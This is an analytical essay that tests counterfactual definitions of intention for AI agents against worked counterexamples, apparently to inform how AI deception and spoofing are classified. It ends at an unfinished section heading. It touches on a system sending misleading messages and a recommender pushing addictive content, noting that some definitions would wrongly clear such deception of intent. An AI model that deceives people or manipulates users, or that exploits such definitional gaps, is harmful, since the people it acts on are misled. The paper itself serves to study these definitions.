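# Counterexamples to counterfactual definitions of intention for AI agents

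## How the counterfactual test of intention works

An agent that acts with an intention acts for a purpose, and the results it intends are the ones it acted in order to produce. Philosophers distinguish this sense of intention from planning to do something later (intending to visit Rome next year) and from doing something on purpose rather than by accident. A counterfactual definition identifies the purpose by comparing the actual world with a slightly different one in which some result of the action no longer depends on the agent.

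Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they had been sure to grow anyway, she would not have bothered. So she waters them with the intention of making them grow. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) turns this inference into a definition: an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent with that outcome guaranteed. It builds on an earlier definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The approach they share can be called the *guarantee test*.

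We can understand Alice without a formal definition of intention, but we need one for artificial agents and for the many concepts that depend on intention. Spoofing, an offence on financial markets, is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before execution and so mislead other traders. Without that intent, it is hard to say what the offence was. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) points out that if a trading algorithm learns this pattern by itself, it is an open question whether any offence took place. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law doesn't need machines to have minds in such cases, because courts have always treated intent as a working tool, inferring it, imputing it and sometimes inventing it. But courts still need a rule for applying it, and the guarantee test is a candidate.

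Deception depends on intention in the same way. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes graded safeguards for research that builds deceptive systems. The safeguards cover a system only if it deceives, which by the paper's definition requires that it *intentionally* cause the target's decision or action. The paper defines "intentionally" using the guarantee test from a 2023 paper on deception by Ward and others. A wrong verdict on intention would therefore misclassify deception as accidental misleading, or the reverse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also rely on their own definition of intention to assign praise, since they hold that an agent deserves none for a good outcome it did not intend.

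### The model behind the test

Applying the test requires knowing what the agent could have done, what would have followed, and how much the agent would have liked it. A *causal influence model* supplies all three. It contains a decision variable, some chance variables and a utility variable, with arrows showing which variables influence which. Every variable except the decision has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows pointing into it.

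Ward and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. In a diagram of the example, a square, D, represents Bob's decision whether to set the fire. Arrows run from D to two circles: I, whether the insurer pays, and C, whether Alice's car burns. Another arrow runs from I to a diamond, U, which represents Bob's utility. The path from D through I to U matters because Bob can influence the payment and cares about it.

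Some inputs, such as the wind on the night of the fire, come from outside the model. A *circumstance* (called a "setting" or "context" in the papers) assigns a value to every such input. Given a circumstance and a choice, the equations determine everything else. The agent doesn't have to know which circumstance holds. It assigns a probability to each and ranks its options by expected utility, which is the average utility across circumstances, weighted by those probabilities.

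Strictly, the agent chooses a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. When there is nothing to observe, as in Bob's case, a policy is just an action. In Ward and colleagues' main example, a recommender system learns whether a user prefers comedy or drama and earns utility when the user watches. One policy is to show each user the genre they prefer, and another is to show everyone addictive content.

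The model describes the world as the agent believes it to be. In an old philosophical example that both papers discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he believed the pedestrian was somebody else, so he did not intend that death.

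The last operation the test needs is *fixing* a variable, which means setting it to the value it has under the chosen policy, whatever the agent does instead. This value need not be the best one. If the chosen policy brings about the outcome only in some circumstances, the fixed variable takes that outcome only in those same circumstances. Fixing removes only the influences on the variable itself, so variables downstream still respond to it by the usual equations.

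### The test in steps

Call the chosen policy π.

1. Work out the expected utility of π.
2. Pick an *alternative*, π̂, from the *reference set*, the list of policies with which it is fair to compare π.
3. Pick a set **Y** of variables, and work out the expected utility of π̂ while the variables in **Y** keep the values they have under π.
4. **Y** qualifies if π̂ is now at least as good for the agent as π.
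5. Throw **Y** out if some smaller part of it already qualifies. A set that survives is a *minimal set*, and the agent intends every outcome in it.

Step 4 is the inequality at the centre of both definitions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[\,U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi}}\,\big]$$

The left side is the expected utility of the chosen policy π. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative policy, with the subscript marking the variables that keep their values from π. The left side needs no subscript because those variables already have these values when the agent follows π.

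Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner state the inequality for actions and use the best alternative in the reference set, which is often doing nothing. In their version, any smaller set of variables must also fail the inequality against every alternative, so adding alternatives can change the verdict. Ward and colleagues state the inequality for policies and allow fixing an outcome in some circumstances but not others, so their version can identify particular outcomes, while Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's identifies whole variables. The two versions work the same way when there is only one alternative and no randomness.

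Minimality excludes incidental results while still allowing reasons that count only together. It also means that if the alternative is as good as the chosen policy before anything is fixed, the agent intends nothing, because the empty set already qualifies and no other set can be minimal.

### The garage fire with numbers

Ward and colleagues tell Bob's story without numbers, so suppose the insurance payment adds 10 to Bob's utility, losing the garage subtracts 3, and his slight regret about Alice's car subtracts 2. The diagram now needs two more arrows into U, one from D for the garage and one from C for the regret. Setting the fire gives Bob 10 − 3 − 2 = 5, and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. The *surplus* of the fire, its utility minus the utility of the alternative when nothing is fixed, is therefore 5.

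There are four sets to try.

| Outcomes fixed as if Bob had set the fire | Bob's utility if he leaves the garage alone | At least 5? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| car burns | −2 | no |
| insurer pays | 10 | yes |
| insurer pays, car burns | 8 | yes |

The last two rows satisfy the inequality, but only the payment alone is minimal. So Bob intends to collect the insurance but does not intend to destroy the car. The car's destruction is a *side effect*, which he foresees and causes but does not aim to produce. He would still have wanted the fire if Alice's car had been certain to be destroyed anyway.

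When utility is a plain sum, and none of the outcomes influences another, there is a shortcut. Write $v_i$ for what the agent gains on outcome $i$ by choosing π over the alternative, and $S$ for the surplus. Then **Y** qualifies exactly when

$$\sum_{i\in\mathbf{Y}} v_i \;\ge\; S .$$

For Bob, the payment contributes 10, the car contributes −2, and the threshold is 5. Under these conditions, an outcome the agent dislikes cannot belong to a minimal set, because dropping it raises the sum. The test separates aims from regretted side effects only in this way. This requires that the values simply add up and that the outcomes are separate, and neither condition always holds.

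Reducing the payment until it is worth 5 to Bob also produces the tie, because the fire and the intact garage then both come to 0 for him. If he sets the fire anyway, he has no intention under the test, which is an odd conclusion about an arsonist with an insurance claim.

The model so far omits that the insurer pays because the garage burns. We can add the burning as a variable, G, which depends on Bob's decision and causes both the payment and the damage to the car. If we assign the loss of 3 to G, setting the fire is still worth 5. If we then fix only G, the garage burns even though Bob does nothing, the insurer pays, the car burns, and Bob ends up with 10 − 3 − 2 = 5, the same as if he had set the fire. The burning of the garage therefore forms a minimal set by itself. The payment does too, since fixing it alone still gives him 10, so Bob intends both under this test.

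That is the right answer, because the burning is his means, and he intends it even though it is itself a loss to him. English law treats means the same way. Ashton cites a 1960 case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official, whatever he meant to do afterwards.

### Three questions that sound alike

The question in the guarantee test is whether the agent would have acted if the outcome had been guaranteed. This is easy to confuse with whether the agent would have acted if the outcome had not followed, or if the action had no influence on the outcome.

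All three appear in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper. They introduce their idea with the second, under which, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action not affected it. They then drop this as a definition, partly because of a case in which a surgeon operates on a cancer patient as the only hope of a cure, and the patient dies. The surgeon would not have operated if the operation had no effect on whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the death.

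They apply the first question to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which sends it down a side track where it kills one. They write that the bystander does not intend that death, because he would have pulled the lever even if the person had not died. Their formal definition requires a different calculation, which compares pulling the lever with leaving it alone when the person on the side track dies either way. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever has a utility of −1, while leaving it alone has a utility of −6 because six people die. The bystander still prefers to pull the lever, so the death is a side effect under the formal definition too.

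In simple cases like this, the choice of question makes no difference, which is probably why people often use the questions interchangeably. When the outcomes are separate and their contributions are simply added, only the difference between acting and not acting matters, and holding one outcome constant at any value removes its contribution to that difference.

The questions can give different answers about the same action. Suppose Carol presses one key to send the same warning to a friend by both email and text message. She gains 10 if at least one arrives and loses 1 by pressing the key, so sending gives her 9 and not sending gives her 0. If the email would not arrive whatever she did, she would still press the key, because the text would get through. Under the first question, then, she did not intend the email to arrive. The same reasoning applies to the text, so she pressed the key without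 intending either message to arrive. If the email were certain to arrive whatever she did, she would not press the key, because not sending would give her 10 and sending would give her 9. Under the guarantee test, then, she intended the email to arrive, and likewise the text. The second question, about what she would do if she had no influence on the email, has no answer until we specify whether the email would arrive anyway, because "no influence" covers both cases.

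The guarantee test does better there, but it has to work with sets of outcomes, as a change to the example shows. Suppose the email carries one half of a password, the text carries the other, and the friend needs both. If the email will not arrive, Carol does not press the key. If the email is guaranteed to arrive, she still presses it, because the friend would otherwise lack the second half. Not sending gives 0, and sending gives 9. The same is true of the text, so testing outcomes one at a time would suggest that she intended neither. If both are guaranteed, not sending gives 10, so she does not press the key. The pair is therefore a minimal set, and Carol intends each half to arrive.

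### What would count against the test

Any definition can be made to look bad by a sufficiently strange story, so it helps to settle in advance what a verdict has to answer to. Ashton derives a list of requirements from criminal law, mostly English, with some American material. The preprint of 2021 has twelve. Ward and colleagues work with seven, from the journal version:

- The agent must foresee that its action can cause the result; freak accidents are out.
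- The result need only be foreseeable, not likely. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill.
- The agent's own beliefs decide what it could foresee and cause.
- Intent does not depend on success.
- An agent that intends an end also intends the steps it must bring about on the way there.
- Side effects can fall under indirect intent, even if nobody desires them.
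- A result of future actions counts only if the agent is committed to those actions.

The preprint's other five requirements are mostly preconditions. The agent must be at least potentially aware of the result, have a real choice, perform the action, and cause the result by performing it. The intent must also exist when the agent acts, so that nobody can invent it afterwards.

Ward and colleagues claim that their definition meets every item on the shorter list except the one about side effects, which they deliberately give up. The law distinguishes *direct intent*, acting in order to bring something about, from *oblique intent*, which covers side effects the agent knows to be virtually certain. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance. He does not aim at the passengers' deaths, and he would still plant the bomb if they were guaranteed to die anyway,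 because their deaths alone would not get him the insurance money. Ashton (2021), in a companion paper, shows that two counterfactual accounts, including Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's, do not count the killings as directly intended, and extends both with a clause for oblique intent. Bob likewise knew what would happen to Alice's car but did not aim at it. These cases are counterexamples to the guarantee test as an account of all legal intent, but not as an account of direct intent, which is all Ward and colleagues claim for it.

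A *counterexample*, then, is a case in which the test yields a verdict that clashes with one of three things.

The first is a considered judgement about the case, one that people still hold after reconsidering it with the facts clearly stated. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who devised the test, accept this standard. They argue almost entirely from cases, and Kleiman-Weiner and others had compared an earlier version, stated with influence diagrams, against people's judgements on many moral dilemmas. Still, a conflict with such judgements seldom settles the matter. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that intention depends on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right, so a defender can always reply that the critic chose the wrong variables or the wrong reference set. That reply is sometimes correct, but a test that gives the right verdict only after someone has adjusted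 the model to produce it is of little use to a court or a safety auditor who does not know the verdict beforehand.

A verdict can also conflict with one of Ashton's requirements. This is a stronger objection because the requirement predates the case, but a defender may reject the requirement, as Ward and colleagues do with the one about side effects.

Finally, a verdict can contradict a theorem claimed for the definition. Ward and colleagues argue that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. It follows that no agent intends an outcome that would be the same under every policy open to it. They also claim that an intended outcome always lies on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. They further claim that, under stated assumptions, a *behavioural test* gives the same verdicts as the definition. This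 test checks whether a system changes what it does once the outcome is fixed. A single model would refute the first claim if it met the theorem's assumptions and the inequality and the minimality clause both held for an outcome the agent could not influence. Such a counterexample can be checked by hand, without relying on intuition.

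## Outcomes that would have happened anyway

An outcome is *overdetermined* when more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Such cases are a problem for the guarantee test because guaranteeing an outcome that is already certain changes nothing. An agent that preferred its action before the guarantee still prefers it afterwards, so the test doesn't count the outcome as a reason for the action, even if the agent badly wanted it.

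*Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) sorts these cases by how the causes interact. In *preemption*, one cause stops another that would have produced the same outcome. For example, one assassin poisons a desert traveller's canteen, but another empties it before he can drink, and he dies of thirst. In *symmetric* overdetermination, both causes operate together. The paper's example is an electric chair with two switches wired in parallel, so that closing either one kills the prisoner. Like a firing squad, this arrangement dilutes responsibility by having several people carry out one killing.

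### The sleeping user

Ward and colleagues discuss a mild case in which the user of their recommender system sometimes falls asleep with the app on, which counts as watching whatever the recommender shows. They conclude that when this happens, the recommender does not intend the user to watch.

The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the user wants comedy with probability 0.4, wants drama with probability 0.4 and is asleep with probability 0.2. Addictive content always gets watched, so its expected reward is 1. Always showing comedy has an expected reward of 0.6, because it gets watched when the user wants comedy or is asleep. Matching the user's taste also has an expected reward of 1, so that policy must be left out of the reference set, or the tie would leave the recommender with no intentions. If we guarantee that the user watches when he wants drama, and change nothing else, the comedy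 policy's expected reward rises to 1 and the inequality holds. Minimality then excludes the case where the user is asleep, because guaranteeing that he watches in that case adds nothing.

Ward and colleagues also use the case against Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier definition. Under that definition, an agent intends a particular outcome if it intends to affect the variable, the outcome is possible under the chosen action, and no other possible value of that variable is better for the agent. They object that a sleeping user is the best result the recommender can get. They conclude that, under this definition, the recommender intends the user to watch only when he is asleep, which is the wrong way round.

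Whether the objection holds depends on which variable records the sleep. In the paper's example, sleep is a value of the user's state, alongside the taste for comedy or drama, and the watching variable has only two values, watch and not watch. Under the addictive policy the user always watches, so watching is the only possible value and trivially the best one, and the earlier definition counts it as intended. It doesn't count the sleep as intended, because the recommender cannot affect the user's state. We get the inverted verdict only if we make "asleep with the app on" a third value of the watching variable and make it worth more than real watching. A smaller objection applies in either model. The earlier definition cannot distinguish between circumstances, so it implies that the recommender intends the user to watch even on the nights when he is asleep.

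### Frankfurt's case

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case meant to show that people can be responsible for something they could not have avoided. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Jones poisons Smith's drink, and Smith dies. If Jones had not poisoned the drink, Black would have handed him a loaded gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith.

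In the retelling in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023), Jones doesn't know that Black is watching. That version isn't a problem for the guarantee test, because as far as Jones knows, whether Smith dies depends on the poison. The test does have a problem when Jones knows about Black.

In the first case, Black's backup plan works with probability *q*, and Jones doesn't mind doing the shooting. Smith's death gives Jones 10 units of utility, and poisoning Smith takes away 1. Poisoning therefore gives Jones 9 and abstaining gives him 10*q*, so he prefers to poison Smith when *q* is below 0.9. If Smith's death were guaranteed, Jones would prefer to abstain, because abstaining would give him 10. The death is therefore intended when *q* is below 0.9. When *q* is above 0.9, Jones does better by abstaining and relying on Black's plan.

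Meanwhile the difference that Jones makes to Smith's chances shrinks towards 0.1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure this difference with a separate notion, the *degree of blameworthiness*. Let $p_a$ be the probability of the bad outcome if the agent does *a*, and $c_a$ the cost of *a* to the agent. The blameworthiness of doing *a* rather than *a′* is

$$\max(0,\;p_a-p_{a'})\times\frac{N-\max(0,\;c_{a'}-c_a)}{N}$$

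and the agent's overall degree is the highest value that any alternative *a′* gives. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger we make it, the less the costs count. The second factor excuses a man who could have saved somebody only by giving up his own life. Jones has no such excuse, since abstaining costs him no more than poisoning, so his degree of blameworthiness is 1 − *q*. His intention stays the same while his blame fades, which is a reasonable division of labour between the two notions.

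The finer version of the test, which fixes outcomes in some circumstances and not in others, does worse here. When *q* is 0.8, abstaining gives Jones 8. Guaranteeing the death only where Black would have failed raises this to 10, so minimality excludes the circumstance where Black would have succeeded. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Jones therefore does not intend Smith's death if Black would have succeeded that night. The same reasoning gave the right answer about the sleeping user, but the recommender's content had no effect on him, whereas the poison killed Smith.

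### A backup that cannot fail

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that if Black is certain to succeed, Jones's blameworthiness is 0, "although he intends to kill him". They find this tolerable because nobody is ever completely certain of such things. In their more realistic variant, Jones votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway, and they think it unreasonable to treat the army's success as certain.

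They assume the intention in the certain case without computing it. If Jones didn't mind shooting, he would abstain and collect 10 when Black made him shoot, so he needs a reason to prefer poison. Suppose shooting Smith reduces his payoff by 3. Then poisoning still gives 10 − 1 = 9, while abstaining gives 10 − 3 = 7.

| Fixed as if Jones had poisoned Smith | Jones's utility if he abstains | At least 9? |
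|---|---|---|
| nothing | 7 | no |
| Smith dies | 7 | no |
| Jones does not shoot | 0 | no |
| Smith dies, Jones does not shoot | 10 | yes |

Guaranteeing only Smith's death doesn't help Jones, since Black still makes him shoot, and guaranteeing only that Jones doesn't shoot leaves Smith alive. Only guaranteeing both beats 9, so the two form a minimal set, and Jones intends both to kill Smith and to avoid shooting him. If we add Black's persuasion as a variable, Smith's death still belongs to every minimal set.

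Smith's death is intended even though he dies whatever Jones does. Ward and colleagues' Corollary 8 rules this out, even for a single circumstance. The example meets the corollary's assumptions, so the corollary is false. There is one decision, every variable has finitely many values, and the outside factors are trivially independent because nothing is left to chance.

### Where the proof fails

The corollary rests on Theorem 7, which links intention to *actual causation*, the relation between an event and what it in fact brought about. The simplest account of actual causation, that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, fails in cases of preemption. In a standard example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. Under the definition that both papers use, we can hold other variables at their actual values while removing the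 cause. If we hold fixed that Billy did not throw and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause.

Jones's poison passes in the same way. Hold fixed that he did not shoot, take away the poison, and Smith lives.

To prove that an agent's decision is an actual cause of whatever the agent intends, Ward and colleagues need another choice under which the outcome does not occur. They use the alternative from the guarantee test and hold nothing else fixed. They argue that the outcome must differ under this alternative, because otherwise fixing the outcome would have had no effect and the minimality condition would already have removed it.

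That step fails because fixing an outcome can be idle by itself and still matter in company. With nothing else fixed, guaranteeing Smith's death leaves Jones at 7. Once we have also fixed that he does not shoot, guaranteeing the death takes him from 0 to 10. The comparison should therefore keep the rest of the minimal set in place:

$$O_{\hat\pi,\,\mathbf{Y}\setminus\{O\}\ \text{fixed}}(e)\;\neq\;O_{\pi}(e)$$

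Here *O* is the outcome, *e* the circumstance, and **Y**∖{*O*} the other members of the minimal set, each fixed wherever the set requires it. The inequality follows from minimality, because if the two sides were equal, fixing *O* in *e* would change nothing and we could drop it. It also gives what the definition of actual causation requires, since that definition lets us hold other variables at their actual values. So Theorem 7 is true, but its proof needs correcting.

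The corollary cannot be fixed this way. Its proof infers that a choice was not an actual cause from the fact that no other choice would have changed the outcome, and cases like Suzy's show that this inference is invalid.

The corollary does hold when the outcome is a minimal set by itself, because guaranteeing that outcome would then change nothing. Starace and colleagues repeat the claim that an agent cannot intentionally cause what it cannot influence, and they are right under their wording of the test, which covers a single outcome. But a test limited to single outcomes also implies that Carol did not intend to send either half of her password. Once we allow sets, we can no longer safely rely on the claim when deciding whether a system deceived someone.

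### Is the verdict better than the corollary?

Someone could defend the corollary as common sense and reject the verdict instead. Jones knows that Smith will die regardless, so he can choose only the method, and he picks the less unpleasant one. On this view, Jones intends to avoid the shooting, but he doesn't intend the death, which is a fixed circumstance of his choice.

A commuter might take the bus to work knowing that a colleague would insist on driving her there if she didn't. Her dislike of the colleague's driving explains why she chose the bus over waiting at home. She was certain to arrive either way, but she brought about her arrival by taking the bus, and most people would still say that she took it to get to work.

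The test also distinguishes well between different versions of Jones. Suppose that Smith's death is worth nothing to him, and he uses poison only because Black would otherwise make him shoot. Poisoning gives −1 and abstaining gives −3. If he were guaranteed not to shoot, abstaining would give 0 and he would prefer it to poisoning, even without the death. This Jones therefore intends only to avoid the shooting. With the costs above, the death becomes intended exactly when it is worth more than 1 to Jones, the cost of the poison. That is also exactly when he would have poisoned Smith had Black never existed, which seems the right place to draw the line.

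So the verdict is closer to ordinary judgement than the corollary's, at least for an agent whose own act causes the outcome. For the sleeping user, the corollary and Theorem 7 both give the right answer. Theorem 7 does so because, whichever variable we hold at its actual value, a different choice of content would not stop the "watching". Replacing the corollary with the theorem therefore removes the bad result without changing this one.

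The verdict on Jones depends on including the shooting as a variable in the model. If we just subtract 3 from his utility for abstaining, Smith's death is the only outcome left to fix, and fixing it leaves Jones with a utility of 7. No set of outcomes then qualifies, so the definition implies that Jones intended nothing when he poisoned Smith.

### Two buttons

The definition gives the right result for Jones because Black acts only if Jones doesn't. Holding "no shooting" fixed removes this backup, so the outcome depends on the poison, which shows what Jones used it for. In symmetric overdetermination, the other cause operates whatever the agent does, and holding variables at their actual values doesn't remove it.

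Suppose two agents each have a button, and either button is enough to cause some harm. Each agent values the harm at 10, earns a fee of 1 for pressing, and is sure that the other will press. Each therefore expects to get 11 by pressing and 10 by not pressing. Together they get 22 if both press and 0 if neither does.

| Fixed as if pressed | One agent abstains | At least 11? | Both abstain | At least 22? |
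|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 10 | no | 0 | no |
| harm | 10 | no | 20 | no |
| fees | 11 | yes | 2 | no |
| harm and fees | 11 | yes | 22 | yes |

Under the test, each agent intends only the fee, even though the harm happened, both agents wanted it, and each did something sufficient to cause it. Under the same test, the pair considered as one agent intends both the fee and the harm.

A defender might accept this. Wanting something is different from intending it, and a person who is paid to watch an execution he approves of does not intend the death. But the test gives the same result for this spectator as for the executioner. Disconnecting one of the buttons leaves every utility in the table unchanged for the agent who presses it. It changes only whether pressing the button has any effect, which the calculation doesn't take into account.

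Beckers made the parallel point about responsibility. In his example, two assassins shoot at the same moment and both bullets pierce the victim's heart. Under the blameworthiness measure, an assassin who is certain the victim will die anyway makes no difference to the outcome, so if both are certain, nobody is responsible. Beckers calls this result unacceptable.

Theorem 7 is true, which makes matters worse for the test. Neither press is an actual cause by itself, because the harm remains if one press is removed and the other is held at its actual value. Only the two presses together count as a cause, and each press is part of it. So under Ward and colleagues' definition, no agent can intend a harm that another agent's simultaneous and independent act was enough to produce. A group could therefore act without intent under this definition just by adding a redundant member.

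### Replies

The simplest reply is the one about the army, that nobody is ever certain. Suppose each agent thinks the other will press with probability 0.999. If one of them abstains with only the fee guaranteed, his expected payoff is 9.99 + 1 = 10.99, just short of 11. The harm now has to join the fee in the minimal set, so it is intended. This rescues Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, though it is uncomfortable that a verdict about killing depends on a 0.001 chance. It doesn't rescue the finer version, where the harm need only be guaranteed in the rare circumstance that the other agent fails to press. When both press, neither intended the harm in the circumstance that actually held. The reply's premise is also doubtful for AI agents, because two copies of one deterministic program, given the same input, could be justifiably certain of each other's choice.

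We could instead change the test by removing the other agent's press. Pressing would then give 11 and abstaining 0, so the agent would intend both the harm and the fee. The agent with the disconnected button would still intend only the fee, so the changed test would distinguish the two agents. But if we may remove the other agent's press, we may also wake the sleeping user, and the recommender would again intend him to watch on nights when its choice made no difference. We would need a rule for which background causes we may remove, and neither definition offers one.

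Beckers repairs the definition of responsibility by giving causation a separate role. An agent who caused the outcome is responsible if he believed that his action raised its probability. He is also responsible if he believed that his action made no difference to the probability, but that another action would have made him less likely to be a cause of the outcome. Beckers uses a broad notion of cause, on which an act counts if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Each press meets that standard, so both agents are responsible. Beckers leaves intention for later work on blame, so a court that must establish intent could still find only that the agents intended to get the fee.

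The remaining option is to judge the group as one agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest this for blame when fishermen together exhaust their stock, and *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) develops the idea. In its example, 100 fishermen share a lake that will die if at least 10 of them overfish, and each is confident that at least 10 others will. Each fisherman has almost no blame individually, but the group has a great deal if its members could have coordinated at a reasonable cost. If no two of them speak the same language, the group's blame is also close to 0.

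The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, then divides the group's blame among its members. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blame, averaged over every order in which the group could assemble. For the two buttons, suppose that agreeing to hold back would have cost the pair 5 more than pressing, and set *N* at 20. The pair's blameworthiness is (20 − 5)/20 = 0.75. Neither agent could have changed the outcome alone, so each adds 0 when counted first and 0.75 when counted second, for an average share of 0.375.

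Carrying this over from blame to intention requires the group to have beliefs, and Friedenberg and Halpern admit that it is unclear what those would be. It also requires a reference set, and the verdict depends on which one we choose. The table compares pressing with neither agent pressing. If we also allow the alternative in which only one of them presses, the pair gets 21 from it, and guaranteeing the missing fee brings that to 22. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version, where a smaller set must fail against every alternative, the fee alone is then sufficient, so the pair no longer intends the harm. Ward and colleagues' version avoids this because it requires only one alternative against which the set is minimal.

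We also can't infer what a group's members intended from the group's intention. Suppose only one of the two agents wants the harm and the other wants only the fees. Together they get 12 from pressing, and neither the harm (10) nor the fees (2) is enough without the other, so the pair still intends the harm. The Shapley value gives each agent 0.375 of the blame, because it depends on what they could have prevented and at what cost. Neither calculation shows which agent wanted the harm.

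## Actions backed by several reasons

An agent can have two reasons that are each enough to make it act, just as two buttons can each be enough to cause a harm. In either case, removing only one of the two doesn't change what happens. The guarantee test works better when an agent has two sufficient reasons than when a harm has two sufficient causes, but only if we guarantee outcomes in sets, and using sets creates other problems.

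### Two deaths and one bomb

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner tell a second story about Louis. His cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella, and Louis plants a bomb at their table. He gains 50 if Rufus dies and another 50 if Sibella dies. We first assume that nobody can catch him, so planting the bomb gives him 100 and leaving it at home gives him 0.

If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would get 50 by leaving the bomb at home and 100 by planting it, so he would still plant it to kill Sibella. Likewise, he would still plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were about to die anyway. A test that guarantees one outcome at a time therefore implies that Louis intended neither death, even though the two deaths were his only reasons for planting the bomb.

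This *one-outcome test* gives a stranger result once Louis can be caught. Jail is worth −200 to him, so with a 30% risk of jail, the bomb is worth 100 − 60 = 40. If Rufus's death were guaranteed, Louis would leave the bomb at home and get 50 instead. The same holds for Sibella's death. The test therefore implies that Louis intends both deaths when he risks jail and neither when he doesn't.

Using minimal sets fixes this problem. Without the risk of jail, Louis gets 100 by planting the bomb. He would also get 100 by leaving it at home if both deaths were guaranteed, but only 50 if one were. The two deaths together form a minimal set, so he intends both.

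Insurance fraud can have the same structure. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) gives the man who bombs his own plane two insurance policies. He wants both to pay, but either would be reason enough to bomb the plane, so he intends neither payment if the definition is applied to each one separately. Ashton mentions two possible repairs. One is to use the minimal set. The other is to merge outcomes that have the same causes, provided that the agent welcomes all of them or dislikes all of them, which would make the two payments a single outcome.

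Ashton also reconstructs the older test from *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015). The reconstruction tests each outcome separately, checking whether the agent's best policy would change if that outcome failed to occur. It also misses both of Louis's aims. However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the older test already used minimal sets, and Ashton calls its original wording a little ambiguous.

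The one-outcome wording that Starace and colleagues use for deception has the same problem. Suppose a system sends a misleading message, gains 3 for each person who acts on it, and loses 2 for sending it. With one recipient, sending gives 3 − 2 = 1. If that person were certain to act anyway, not sending would give 3, so under this definition the system intends the person to act, and the deception is intentional. With two recipients, sending gives 4, while not sending would give only 3 if one of them were certain to act. The definition therefore implies that the system intends neither person to act, and the same holds for each person in any larger group. One could treat "everyone acts on the message" as a single outcome, but without a minimality clause, such a compound outcome could include any side effect.

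### The quota

For separate outcomes whose values simply add up, a set **Y** qualifies, as in the garage fire, when its total value reaches the surplus $S$. Suppose that the only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0. If $v_i$ is again the value of outcome $i$, and $c$ is the cost of acting, including any unwelcome outcomes, then $S$ is the total value of the welcome outcomes minus $c$. A little rearranging gives

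$$\sum_{i\in\mathbf{Y}} v_i \ge S \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \sum_{i\notin\mathbf{Y}} v_i \le c .$$

So guaranteeing some of the outcomes stops the agent exactly when the reasons left over no longer outweigh the cost.

The surplus works as a quota, and an outcome counts as intended if it can tip some collection of other reasons over that quota. Formally, there must be a set **T** of other welcome outcomes such that

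$$\sum_{j\in\mathbf{T}} v_j \;<\; S \;\le\; v_i+\sum_{j\in\mathbf{T}} v_j .$$

If such a **T** exists, we can add $i$ to it and then remove members until no more can be removed. We never remove $i$, because **T** falls short without it, so the remaining set is minimal and contains $i$.

It follows that the agent always intends the outcome it values most. If we add up the reasons from largest to smallest and stop as soon as the total reaches the quota, every reason we added is needed. Removing the last one would leave the total below the quota, and removing any other would lower the total by at least as much.

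Lawyers use a similar test for causes, called *NESS* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which is close to the test by which Beckers held both assassins responsible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) credits the idea to Hart and Honoré and its detailed development to Wright.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains Wright's distinction between strong and weak necessity. An event is strongly necessary if the result would not have happened without it. It is weakly necessary if some set of conditions sufficient for the result would not be sufficient without it, whether or not other sufficient sets exist.

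The two forms of the guarantee test differ in the same way. When values add up, guaranteeing an outcome removes it as a motive, so the one-outcome test counts only reasons without which the agent would not have acted, which is strong necessity. The test with minimal sets requires only weak necessity, which means that a reason is a necessary element of a set of reasons sufficient for acting. Every member of a minimal set meets this condition, because the reasons outside the set do not outweigh the cost, but by minimality they do once that member is added back. Each of the two deaths was a reason for Louis's bomb in the sense in which each of two bullets is a cause of one killing.

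Searching through sets can take a lot of computation, though. If a misleading message has a hundred recipients, there are $2^{100}$ sets to try. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding what an agent intends is, in general, complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class computer scientists believe is harder than NP. They hope that few outcomes matter in practice. If no minimal set has more than *k* members, the work grows only as a polynomial of degree *k*. This limit helps little with the message, because the only minimal set there contains all hundred recipients.

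### Alice's donation

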